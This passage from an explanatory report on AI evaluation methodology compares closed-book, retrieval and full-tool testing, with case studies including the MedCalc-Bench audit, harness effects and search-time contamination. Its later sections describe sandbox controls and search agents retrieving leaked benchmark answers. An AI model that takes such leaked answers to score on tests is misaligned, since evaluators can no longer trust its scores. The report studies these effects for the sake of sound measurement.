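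For example, the Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates how well the kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine. For a man, it is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine level), with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. One patient is 51 and weighs 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 at a clinic and 2.0 at an emergency department six days later. The benchmark's expected answer uses the emergency reading, which gives 89 × 49 ÷ 144, or 30.3 millilitres per minute.

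GLM-4.7 chose the clinic reading, which would double the result to 60.6. So a model can get the question wrong by choosing the wrong reading, even if it knows the formula and calculates correctly. It can also misremember the formula or miscalculate.

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (March 2026), Krohn-Grimberghe tested what happens when the prompt includes the right calculator's specification, which contains the formula or scoring table, the values it needs and their units.

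| Model | Questions | Without the specification | With it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 29.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 49.5 |

Extra instructions on how to choose readings and work through the calculation made little difference. GLM-4.6V rose to 82.0% and GLM-4.7 fell to 84.0%.

Krohn-Grimberghe then gave a stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the extra instructions. GPT-5.2 also had search and other tools, and it answered 140 of the questions correctly. Of the remaining 58, Krohn-Grimberghe blamed 19 on the answer key or the marking, judged 10 ambiguous and counted 29 as likely mistakes by the model.

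From these results, Krohn-Grimberghe divided the benchmark's difficulty into about 30 points for recalling formulas, 5 to 13 for arithmetic and 3 to 5 for extracting the right values from the patient's notes. On this view, MedCalc-Bench mostly tests memory and calculation instead of the clinical reasoning it is supposed to measure. A competent doctor has to take the right values from a chart but doesn't have to know the formula by heart.

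### Does the split hold up?

Of the three figures, only the recall figure comes from adding a single aid, and that aid did more than supply a formula. The specification also listed the values to look for, which helped with extraction, and showed which version of the formula the benchmark used. Some kidney formulas, for instance, have both a 2009 and a 2021 version, and a model that can recall both could lose the mark by picking the wrong one. The open-book prompt also changed the instructions and the required answer format.

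The specifications came from the benchmark's own calculator code, in which Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors. In one case, a misspelled name in the code prevented patients with liver disease from getting the points for it. A model that recalled the correct rule could therefore lose marks under the original answer key. Krohn-Grimberghe used corrected calculators to mark the affected answers, but the errors make it harder to treat every wrong answer as a failure of recall.

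Unrecorded code use is another problem. Both models could run Python, although nobody told them to. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used it on some baseline questions, which could explain why the model beat its successor by 16 points. If so, its 51.9% is not a closed-book score, and its score without tools would probably have been lower. The two models also ran in different harnesses.

GLM-4.7 may have used Python more often once it had the specification, because a formula in the prompt is easy to turn into a short program. Some of its 49.5-point gain would then have come from better arithmetic, so the gain isn't necessarily a better measure of recall. A log of when each model ran code would help settle this.

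Even with perfect logs, the number of points attributed to formula recall would depend on which obstacle the evaluator removed first. Suppose recalling the formula is independent of the other steps. GLM-4.6V gets 81.5% right with the formula supplied and 51.9% without it, so it must recall the formula 63.7% of the time (0.519 ÷ 0.815). Supplying formulas first adds 29.6 points. If the evaluator instead made extraction and arithmetic perfect first, the score would rise by 11.8 points, to 63.7%, and supplying formulas would then add 36.3.

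The figures for arithmetic and extraction have weaker support. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2 to arithmetic, but GPT-5.2 may also have been better at reading the notes. GLM-4.6V's remaining mistakes included many extraction failures as well as imprecise calculations. The 3 to 5 points attributed to extraction are roughly GPT-5.2's remaining error rate, which also includes some calculation errors and faulty questions. Extraction may therefore account for much more than 3 to 5 points of the weaker model's errors.

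The estimate of the highest achievable score also assumes that GPT-5.2 would correctly answer all 902 questions that GLM-4.6V got right, though GPT-5.2 never answered them. Adding the 140 other questions that GPT-5.2 got right gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. Counting the faulty and ambiguous questions as correct raises this to 97.4%. If GPT-5.2 failed 5% of the 902 questions, its score would be 90.6% instead of 94.7%.

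Testing a second model only on the questions the first one failed can raise the combined score but never lower it. The score would rise even if the two models were equally good, because some mistakes are random and a second attempt will fix a few. An evaluator who wants a score for GPT-5.2 has to give it all 1,100 questions.

None of this undermines the main result. Two models improved by 30 and 50 points when they had the specification, so their scores without it are a poor guide to how well they would do if given a medical calculator's rules.

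### Engineering problems with equations and with Python

Supplying formulas made much less difference on *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 150 problem templates across five branches of engineering. Each template is a program that picks realistic numbers, writes a question and works out the intermediate steps and the answer. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, includes experiments that supplied equations or offered Python.

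In the open-book experiment, the prompt listed the equations for each problem but no data tables or constants. The open-tool experiment let models run Python up to eight times before answering. In the scores below, partly correct answers get half credit.

| Aid | Model | Score without | Score with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | gpt-oss-20b | 81.0% | 87.8% | +6.8 |
| Equations | GPT-5.4 mini | 85.3% | 83.7% | −1.6 |
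| Equations | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.0% | 98.9% | +0.9 |
| Python | GPT-5.4 mini | 86.2% | 85.9% | −0.3 |
| Python | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.2% | 99.2% | +1.0 |

Only the gain for gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, was statistically clear. Part of it arose because the model ran out of space before answering less often. On the 388 questions it answered both times, the gain was 4.4 points. Gull and colleagues concluded that recalling equations held back only the weakest of the three models.

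The Python result is harder to interpret because the models could choose whether to run Python. Engineers read 39 of GPT-5.4 mini's wrong answers from the main evaluation and attributed 29 to calculation slips, so help with arithmetic should have been useful. But the model ran Python on only 18% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 ran it on 66%, but was already close to a perfect score. The experiment therefore measured the effect of offering Python, and GPT-5.4 mini might have done better if required to use it.

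Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason longer before answering helped far more than either aid. Its score rose from 86.2% to 96.4% on the 450 questions from the Python experiment.

### Why formulas helped more in medicine

On both benchmarks, formulas help models that don't already know them. Engineers read 40 of gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers and classed 18 as conceptual errors, such as using the wrong formula or setting up the problem incorrectly. gpt-oss-20b made more of these errors than the other models they examined, and it was the only one that clearly gained from the equations.

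Limited room to improve can't fully explain why reference material helped less on EngTrace than on MedCalc-Bench. Claude Sonnet 5 had almost no room to improve on EngTrace, but GPT-5.4 mini could have gained almost 15 points and gained nothing. The gap also remains when gains are measured as a share of each model's errors. The specification removed 62% of GLM-4.6V's errors on MedCalc-Bench, while the equations removed only 36% of gpt-oss-20b's errors on EngTrace.

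The kind of formula probably matters. Many of the engineering equations express physical laws found in any standard textbook, so they will have appeared often in a model's training data. Medical calculators may depend on arbitrary cut-offs, point scores and coefficients, and committees revise them. The number of points a scoring system gives for kidney disease can't be derived from first principles, even with a good understanding of the disease.

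Some EngTrace questions also include the equation. One asks for the viscosity of a gas and gives both the formula and every value it needs, so adding the formula to the prompt again would provide no new information. The model Qwen3-235B still miscalculated and gave an answer about three times too high.

The aids also differed. EngTrace's prompt contained only equations, while the MedCalc-Bench specification also listed the values to extract, their units and the version to use. This extra help may account for some of the larger gain on MedCalc-Bench. The models differed as well, so the results can't show how much of the gap each of these explanations accounts for.

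Both experiments gave the model the right formulas, whereas candidates in the engineering licensing exam have to find them. An evaluator could test this skill by putting all 55 medical specifications in a single searchable document and having the model find the right one.

Separating recall from arithmetic would require a design like ABIM's, which tested two changes in every combination. An evaluator could give the same model every MedCalc-Bench question four times: with the formula, with Python, with both, and with neither. The prompts should otherwise be identical, and the harness should require Python in the two conditions that include it and block it in the other two. Krohn-Grimberghe also recommends marking the extracted values separately from the final answer, which would show how often a model reads the wrong number from the notes.

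## Choosing closed-book, retrieval or full tool access for an AI system

An evaluator who can run every combination of aids still has to decide which score is relevant to their question. A hospital, a journalist and a government safety institute might all ask how well the same model handles medicine doses, and each would need a different test.

### Four claims and the conditions they need

The choice starts with the claim the score should support, as in the legal research example. Most claims about AI systems fit one row of this table.

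| Claim | Condition it needs | What goes wrong under another condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the weights contain | Closed-book | With a search tool, the model gets credit for facts it found during the test |
| How well the model uses supplied material | Retrieval, with the right text in the prompt or collection | A closed-book test measures memory, and on the open web the model can find the answer elsewhere |
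| How a product will perform in use | The product's own harness, tools and limits | Weaker tools usually make the product look worse than it is, and stronger ones make it look better |
| The most someone could achieve with the model | Full tools, several harnesses and a generous budget | A poor set-up makes the model look less capable than it is |

The evaluator can then work through five steps:

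1. Write down the claim, and say whether it is about the weights or a whole system.
2. Pick the matching condition.
3. List the target and access skills in that condition, and supply the access skills where possible.
4. Set limits on tokens, time and attempts that suit the claim.
5. Run at least one other condition on the same questions, to see where the system loses marks.

In the retrieval condition, a model that learned the answer in training can get full marks without using the supplied text. The evaluator can detect this by changing some of the figures in the text. If the real label gives a maximum of 50 mg and the altered copy gives 40 mg, a model that answers 50 has recalled the figure from training instead of taking it from the text.

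### A medicine-dosing assistant

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models for an assistant that will answer pharmacists' questions by searching the hospital's drug database and using a calculator. One test question is about the patient from MedCalc-Bench who weighs 49 kg and has a creatinine clearance of 30.3 millilitres per minute. The drug's label gives a dose of 10 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, or every 24 hours if clearance is below 50. The assistant has to find the label, pick the right blood test, calculate the clearance and apply the rule to reach the right answer, 490 mg once a day.

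The evaluator runs 200 such questions under four conditions. These results are invented.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 74% | 62% |
| Right label in the prompt, with a calculator | 91% | 93% |
| The hospital's own system | 81% | 88% |
| Best of five harnesses, with a large budget | 96% | 96% |

Model A remembers more labels, so a hospital that went by the closed-book scores would choose it and get 14 more wrong answers in every 200 questions. The second and third rows show that model A drops 10 points when it has to find the label itself, and model B drops 5. If nothing else differs between the two conditions, better search would help the hospital with either model.

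The last row is of little use to the hospital, which isn't going to build five harnesses. It would interest a company considering building a better assistant, or a safety evaluator who wants to know what someone could do with the model outside the hospital's safeguards.

Whether an answer is correct depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a typing error in the database gives the dose as 100 mg per kilogram, ten times the proper dose. A model that answers 4,900 mg has used the supplied material correctly, but in a hospital the assistant should question the label. It can do so only if it knows roughly what the usual dose is, so the knowledge in its weights matters even for a product with a database.

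The product claim also depends on who asks the questions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which AI systems handled customer service tasks for a shop. Their success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made the systems look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The hospital should therefore test its assistant with real pharmacists, or at least with questions that pharmacists have asked.

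### What it means to say that a model can do something

"Can" means different things in these claims. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities. They argue, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried".

Under their full definition, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and count the prompt, the method of picking words from the model's probabilities and the rest of the harness as background conditions. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where an expert is checking whether a vase is a forgery.

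A model can be "trying" without having intentions. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when asked for 24 + 34, and stay the same when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that has been told to answer 57 to every question would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

On this account, a tool rule specifies part of the background conditions. "The model can answer dosing questions" is incomplete until someone adds "from memory" or "with the label and a calculator". A model has a capability if it can succeed under some set of conditions, so a fair success rate under one good set can show that it has the capability. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed under the conditions the evaluator tried.

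The definition also separates capability from usefulness. Suppose a model refuses 20 of the 200 dosing questions and gets 171 of the others right. Harding and Sharadin would set the refusals aside when judging its capability, so it would score 171 out of 180, or 95%. A pharmacist who needs all 200 answers would get correct ones for only 85.5% of the questions. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction with a hypothetical filter that blocks every harmful answer. The model still has the general ability to produce such answers, but not when it is deployed with the filter.

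Tools complicate the check on trying. Suppose a harness works out the whole dose and returns "490 mg once a day", and the model copies it. If the evaluator changes the patient's weight, the tool recalculates and the final answer changes, just as it would if the model had done the work. The evaluator could instead change the weight in the question but freeze the tool's reply. A model that only copies will still return 490 mg, whereas one that works out the dose should give a different answer or point out the mismatch.

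### Does the credit belong to the model or the harness?

If the harness is only a background condition, the weights get the credit for a success, as an expert does for spotting a forgery in good light. This is harder to accept when the harness plans the work, checks it and retries failures. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by treating the boundary of a model as largely a convention, and they suggest that very complex software around a model may in effect create a new model.

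Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often affects scores more than the choice between similarly strong models. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects. The minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls or shorten the record of the work. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier point.

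| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. In six of the nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses, the model that scored higher in one harness scored lower in the other.

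The experiment somewhat favours the harness, because the researchers chose models with similar leaderboard scores and a deliberately bare starting harness. A weaker third model or a better first harness would have made the contrast smaller. Two of the six ranking reversals also depend on a single attempt, since Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by half a point, or one attempt in 200. The gain from the full harness is much harder to attribute to chance.

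Even with perfect data, there may be no single right way to divide a score difference between the model and the harness. GLM-5.1 in the full harness scored 10.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 in the minimal one. If we switch to GLM-5.1 first, in the minimal harness, the score falls by 2.5 points, and the full harness then adds 13. If we switch to the full harness first, the score rises by 8.5 points, and GLM-5.1 then adds 2. So GLM-5.1 looks either slightly worse or slightly better than GPT-5.4, depending on which change we count first.

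One response is that customers buy the model and harness together, so separating them is artificial. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree for deployed products, but reply that anyone who ranks models has to isolate what the model contributes. They accept either putting every model in one harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only, or varying both model and harness and reporting how the results change.

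Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, took the second approach on a larger scale, with four general-purpose harnesses, up to four models and six benchmarks. The ranking of the harnesses depended on the model and the benchmark, although OpenCode came first on average. They use the term "harness-use capability" for how well a model can work through a particular set of tools and formats. A harness that is too awkward for a model can hide the model's abilities, and one with a lot of built-in help can do part of the task for it.

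In exam terms, using the harness is an access skill when the claim is about the model's weights, and a target skill when the claim is about how well the model works as an agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Attributing a result to one part of a harness requires a narrower test. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends stating what support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. For instance, if a planning tool doubles the amount of text a model may write, the benefit might come from the extra text rather than the planning.

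Testing the parts separately can also miss what they do together. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out in *Just aware enough* that studying single drones tells us little about what a swarm can do. What to test therefore depends on the decision. A company that will put a model into its own harness needs to compare models in that harness. A hospital buying a finished assistant can compare finished assistants without working out how much each part contributes.

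### Harnesses written by stronger models

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much of a model's work a harness can do. The researchers asked strong models to write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. Each strong model could practise on 195 labelled examples. The researchers then ran the harness it wrote on the full test, 3,900 questions from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want.

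With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four benchmarks, and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. With the new harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3%, and the best run reached 91.2%. It scored 93.9% in a harness that people had designed. When it wrote its own harness, it averaged 65.6% or 70.6%, depending on which coding software it used.

Some of this gain probably came from removing access barriers. On one benchmark where every question has two options, the plain prompt scored 41.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wrongly formatted answers may partly explain this, and all 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini included code to enforce or read the answer format.

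Much of the rest came from replacing the model with code or fixed rules, which answered 86% of the questions in the run that scored 91.2% and essentially all of them in another that scored 87.9%. Qian and colleagues suggest that harnesses mainly bring out abilities the weaker model already has but doesn't reliably use. That can't explain the second run, where the weaker model had almost nothing to do. The 87.9% shows that a strong model can write a program that answers these questions, which is impressive but is very little evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do.

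An evaluator can check how much of a score comes from the harness by replacing the model with a much weaker one, or with random answers, and keeping the harness the same. If the score hardly changes, most of it comes from the harness. This is like giving a pupil's programmed calculator to someone who hasn't taken the course.

More help doesn't always improve results, either. A stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, rose from 76.1% to an average of 87.1%, but it did worse than with a plain prompt in 9 of 20 combinations of harness-writer and benchmark. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do should therefore also try a simple set-up.

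Divided credit matters less when a benchmark's designers say what they are measuring, but they often don't. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that appear in company reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. The researchers found an explicit statement of what was being measured for only two of the other eight, and had to infer it for the rest.

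Seven of the eight benchmarks report the share of tasks passed, often under a broad label such as "software engineering capability". Berndt and colleagues note that passing tests on a finished change is evidence of implementation skill, but doesn't establish that a system can design software, review code or maintain it for years. The benchmarks also describe their tasks inconsistently, and only two of the seven with usable public data recorded difficulty.

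The study is preliminary. One author read the papers and inferred the missing labels with help from a language model. The study doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is invalid. But unless a paper states what its benchmark is meant to measure, a reader can't tell whether a harness that finds the relevant file for the model is removing an unrelated difficulty or doing part of the task being tested.

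### How AI systems differ from exam candidates

An evaluator can run the same model under every access rule, whereas an exam board usually has to choose one because a candidate can't take the same exam afresh under another. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard with 548 entries, each one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The leaderboard's operator used the same harness for every entry, so readers can compare the settings directly.

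Repeat runs also let an evaluator try ten conditions and publish only the best result, which will partly reflect luck. It is therefore still worth copying exam boards, which set the rules before the exam. The evaluator can run every condition but should decide beforehand which one the main claim will be based on.

Models also have no legal right to an accommodation, so only the part of accommodation practice that concerns accuracy applies to them. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can hold different models back in different ways, so a fair comparison of capabilities may need a different prompt for each model. This resembles an accommodation, but its purpose is to avoid misleading people who rely on the score.

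A third difference is that developers may train a model to rely on tools. Given a closed-book question, such a model might send a search request that goes unanswered and score zero on a fact it could have recalled. Telling the model that it has no tools, and checking that it has understood, removes some of this problem. Exam boards address a similar problem by letting candidates practise with the permitted calculator or handbook. Models can also depend on a particular harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case where a harness tuned for one model gave a lower score with another.

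Schools also ban calculators to make young pupils learn arithmetic. This reason applies poorly to AI evaluation, because using a tool in a test doesn't make a model with fixed weights any worse at working without one. But developers respond to tests, so if every popular benchmark allowed search, they would have less reason to care how much a model remembers, and outsiders might not notice a decline in recall.

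Exam rules are least useful as a guide when a system can write new tools. A board can publish a list of approved calculators and be fairly sure what each will do. A list that includes code execution permits any program the model can write within its limits, including one that solves the whole question. The evaluator still has to check each question, but must consider what a capable model could build with the tool as well as what comes with it.

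It also matters who wrote the program. If a model writes a solver during the test, it is reasonable to credit it with both the solver and the answer, because the same weights produced both. This is closer to a pupil deriving a formula than to one bringing a crib sheet. If a stronger model wrote the solver before the test, the model being tested deserves credit only for using it.

### Is a closed-book test an artificial limit?

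One argument against closed-book tests is that few people now need a model to work that way. A dosing assistant without a drug database would be a bad product, and its closed-book score would mostly reflect how many drug labels it had memorized. The MedCalc-Bench audit found this problem in a benchmark that people treated as a test of clinical reasoning. A closed-book test can also reward the wrong behaviour, since a careful assistant should look up a dose instead of relying on memory.

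A deeper objection is that nobody can test the weights completely alone. The weights only turn a string of text fragments into a score for each possible next fragment, so other software has to split up the question, choose among the scores and decide when to stop. Harding and Sharadin count all of this as background conditions. On their view, closed-book testing is one set of conditions among many and has no special status as a test of the "real" model.

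The practical case for keeping closed-book tests is stronger. A closed-book test costs little to run, and the evaluator can repeat it next year without worrying that the web has changed. It measures the knowledge a model brings to a search, including what it needs to recognize when a source looks wrong. In the trial with doctors and UpToDate, the exam still separated strong candidates from weak ones, which suggests that such knowledge remains useful when people can look things up. Evaluators can test directly whether the same is true of AI models.

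A product's tools can also fail. If the hospital's database goes down, the assistant might refuse to answer, or it might answer from memory without saying so. A closed-book test with the hospital's usual instructions would show which it does and how often the remembered doses are wrong.

Closed-book tests therefore seem worth keeping as a diagnosis, though they are a poor basis for choosing a product. The objection that their limits are artificial holds when people use a closed-book score to predict how a system will perform in use, but it has little force when the claim is about what the model's weights contain.

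### Limits on tokens, time and attempts

A tool rule also needs to limit the resources a system can use. Most evaluators limit some combination of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), running time, steps and attempts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, for example, limited each model to 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step. As with extra time for human candidates, the right limit depends on whether the test is meant to measure speed. A pharmacist may need an answer within a minute, while someone looking for a flaw in a program can leave a model running all weekend.

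Giving two models the same budget can favour one of them, depending on whether the budget is set in tokens, money or time. Suppose model C uses 2,000 tokens per question at $10 per million, and model D uses 8,000 at $2 per million. C costs 2 cents a question and D costs 1.6 cents. A limit of 4,000 tokens would cut off D, even though it is cheaper, while a limit of 1.8 cents would cut off C. The effect of a time limit might depend on how busy each company's computers were that day. The choice of limit is clearest when the evaluation is meant to support a claim about a product, because the evaluator can copy the limits that customers will face.

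Evaluators also need to know whether a system failed or ran out of budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often runs ended normally with output the grader could mark, correct or not. Two systems might both solve 60% of tasks, but one could finish every task and get 40% wrong while the other hits the limit on 40%. A larger budget is more likely to help the second. But more tokens don't guarantee a better result. In the same study, some runs used few tokens because they stopped too early, and others used many because they kept repeating failed actions.

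Repeated attempts can greatly raise a score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But an average of 20% could also mean that the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, in which case ten attempts would leave the score at 20%. The evaluator has to run the repeated attempts to learn how much they change the score.

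Someone also has to recognize the successful attempt. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, so ten tries may be realistic. Ten different doses don't help a pharmacist who has no reliable way to choose between them. For the dosing assistant, the hospital should normally score the one answer that the pharmacist will see. If the product generates ten answers and selects one, the test should include that selection step.

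### Official guidance on dangerous capabilities

Budgets and tools matter most when an evaluator wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous. An attacker can search the web, run code, try several harnesses and start again after a failure. A low score on a closed-book quiz about computer security is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone break into a network.

Official guidance supports matching the test to its purpose. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, published advice for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises them to settle the purpose first, such as assessing the risk of cyber misuse. They should then grade every model's answers in the same way, but can be more flexible about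 how they obtain those answers. When the goal is to learn what a model is capable of, they may need to adapt the prompt to the model.

The International Network calls this work "capability elicitation". An evaluator looking for the upper limit might revise the prompts over several runs to reduce refusals or help the model understand the task. Too little effort can understate what the model can do, but too much tuning on the test questions can give results that don't hold on new ones. The advice is to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. When the aim is to measure typical performance, the set-up should instead reflect how people will use the model.

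The same document is less useful on tools because it doesn't cover tests of agents. It refers readers to other guidance, including NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and says it covers both language models and agent systems. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a response to the draft, the draft treats the software around an agent as a setting that the evaluator chooses. It also covers limits on tokens, time and cost, and when to stop an open-ended task.

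According to the International Network's summary, Europe's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions. That is a good reason for misuse tests to include the tools a realistic attacker would have.

Full tool access can also exaggerate the danger a model adds. Suppose 30% of novices complete a risky task with a search engine alone, and 45% do so with a search engine and the model. The model accounts for only 15 points of the 45%. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know both the total and the difference. The International Network treats such "human uplift" studies, which compare people using AI with people using something like an internet search, as a separate kind of evaluation.

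Cost limits how thorough an evaluation can be. The International Network leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice. If a model's success rate is still rising when the money runs out, the evaluator has found a level the model can reach, but the most someone could achieve with it may be much higher.

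## Limiting and checking what permitted tools can reach

"Calculators allowed" could mean a four-function pocket calculator or a phone with a web browser, so exam bodies have to specify the device. For school maths tests, Questar Assessment's *Mississippi Assessment Program (MAP) Calculator, Ruler, and Protractor Policy* (2015) allowed no calculator in grades 3 to 5, a four-function calculator with square root and percentage keys in grades 6 and 7, a scientific calculator in grade 8 and a graphing calculator in high school. It banned phones, tablets, laptops and any calculator that has a typewriter-style keyboard or does algebra for everyone.

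Staff also had to confirm that every calculator's memory was empty before and after each session. Clearing it beforehand removes stored notes and programs, and clearing it afterwards stops a pupil from passing questions to someone who takes the test later. Cognia's *NM-MSSA Mathematics Calculator Policy* (2025), for New Mexico, requires only the check before the session.

These rules make the test less like ordinary life, where most people would use their phone. They can also prevent students from using a calculator they know well. Cognia tells students to be "thoroughly familiar" with the calculator they plan to use, which is harder if the only one available is on the test screen. NAEP reduces this problem by making its on-screen calculators look and behave almost exactly like two Texas Instruments models. Mississippi's on-screen calculator had only four functions, so older students still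 needed a handheld one.

Each exam rule has a rough equivalent for AI tools:

| Exam rule | Leak it prevents | Cost | AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved types of calculator | The device does the algebra for the candidate | Candidates may have to give up a familiar device | A fixed list of tools, with limits on what each can do |
| No phones or keyboards | Candidates contact other people, search the web or store text | Less like everyday work | A sandbox (a sealed-off computer) without network access |
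| Memory cleared before and after | Notes come in and questions go out | Candidates lose programs they wrote themselves | A fresh sandbox for each question, with no saved files or memory |
| One on-screen calculator | Candidates bring devices of different power | Some candidates have never used it | The same tool for every model |
| Approved websites only | Candidates find answers or get help on other sites | Useful sites may be missing | Blocked or approved sites |
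| One locked reference source | Candidates find the exam's answers elsewhere | No test of choosing a source | A frozen document collection |

An invigilator can't see everything a candidate types into a calculator, but a harness can record every request a model makes and every result it gets back, so evaluators can check afterwards whether the controls worked.

### Benchmark answers on the web

A model with web access may find the test itself, because researchers publish benchmarks online and other people copy them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened with three search agents from the company Perplexity. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA, which tests short facts, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. They logged the address of every page the agents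 retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the drop amounts to only about 13 of the 2,500 HLE questions, or half a percentage point on the overall score.

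Blocking the source of a leak and rerunning the same questions gives better evidence of the leak's effect than comparing questions with and without leaks, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, blocking Hugging Face lowered one agent's accuracy on the questions with leaks, even though the agents had done no better on those questions than on the rest.

Matching addresses on a single site misses leaks elsewhere. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, using six medical benchmarks and an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. They matched web addresses to find search results that pointed to a benchmark, and measured how much text a page shared with a question to find pages that had its wording or source but no answer. To find pages with both question and answer, they had another language model judge whether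 the page gave the answer. On one benchmark, where people had labelled the leaks by hand, this judge found 83% of them and raised no false alarms.

| Benchmark | Questions | Agent retrieved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| HLE, medical questions | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

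Only pages that contained the answer consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it retrieved such a page and 79% of the time one step later. Part of this increase may come from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong.

They conclude that search-time contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, which seems too much for leaked answers alone to explain. The figure apparently comes from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions where no search result pointed to a benchmark. The agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 questions. If it had got all three wrong, its score would have fallen by 2 points. The detector may have missed some leaks, and the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

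A high leak rate doesn't always inflate the score, either. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly. On a harder benchmark, the same leak rate could make the score meaningless.

### Blocked sites and frozen collections

Blocking known sites is easy and keeps the rest of the live web available, but the list is never complete. After improving its leak checks, Anthropic corrected two scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Both were on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In a multi-agent set-up, the new check flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The system still got eight right, so its score fell from 86.81%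 to 86.57%.

Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Anthropic used that method for the three leaks it found in its best single-agent run. The method is quicker, but it assumes that the model couldn't have solved the questions honestly.

Evaluators can also limit search results to pages from before the benchmark's release. Han and colleagues found that this lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, though scores stayed well above those without search. The filter relied on dates in page metadata, which can be missing. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting questions, concluded that date filters weren't enough and recommended stronger safeguards or frozen, dated copies of the web.

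In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search for supporting pages, which people then checked. To make the search realistic, they added pages that looked relevant but didn't support the answer. The collection has 100,195 documents and covers 830 of the original 1,266 questions. They dropped the rest mainly because o3 or the human checkers couldn't assemble enough evidence, or because pages wouldn't load.

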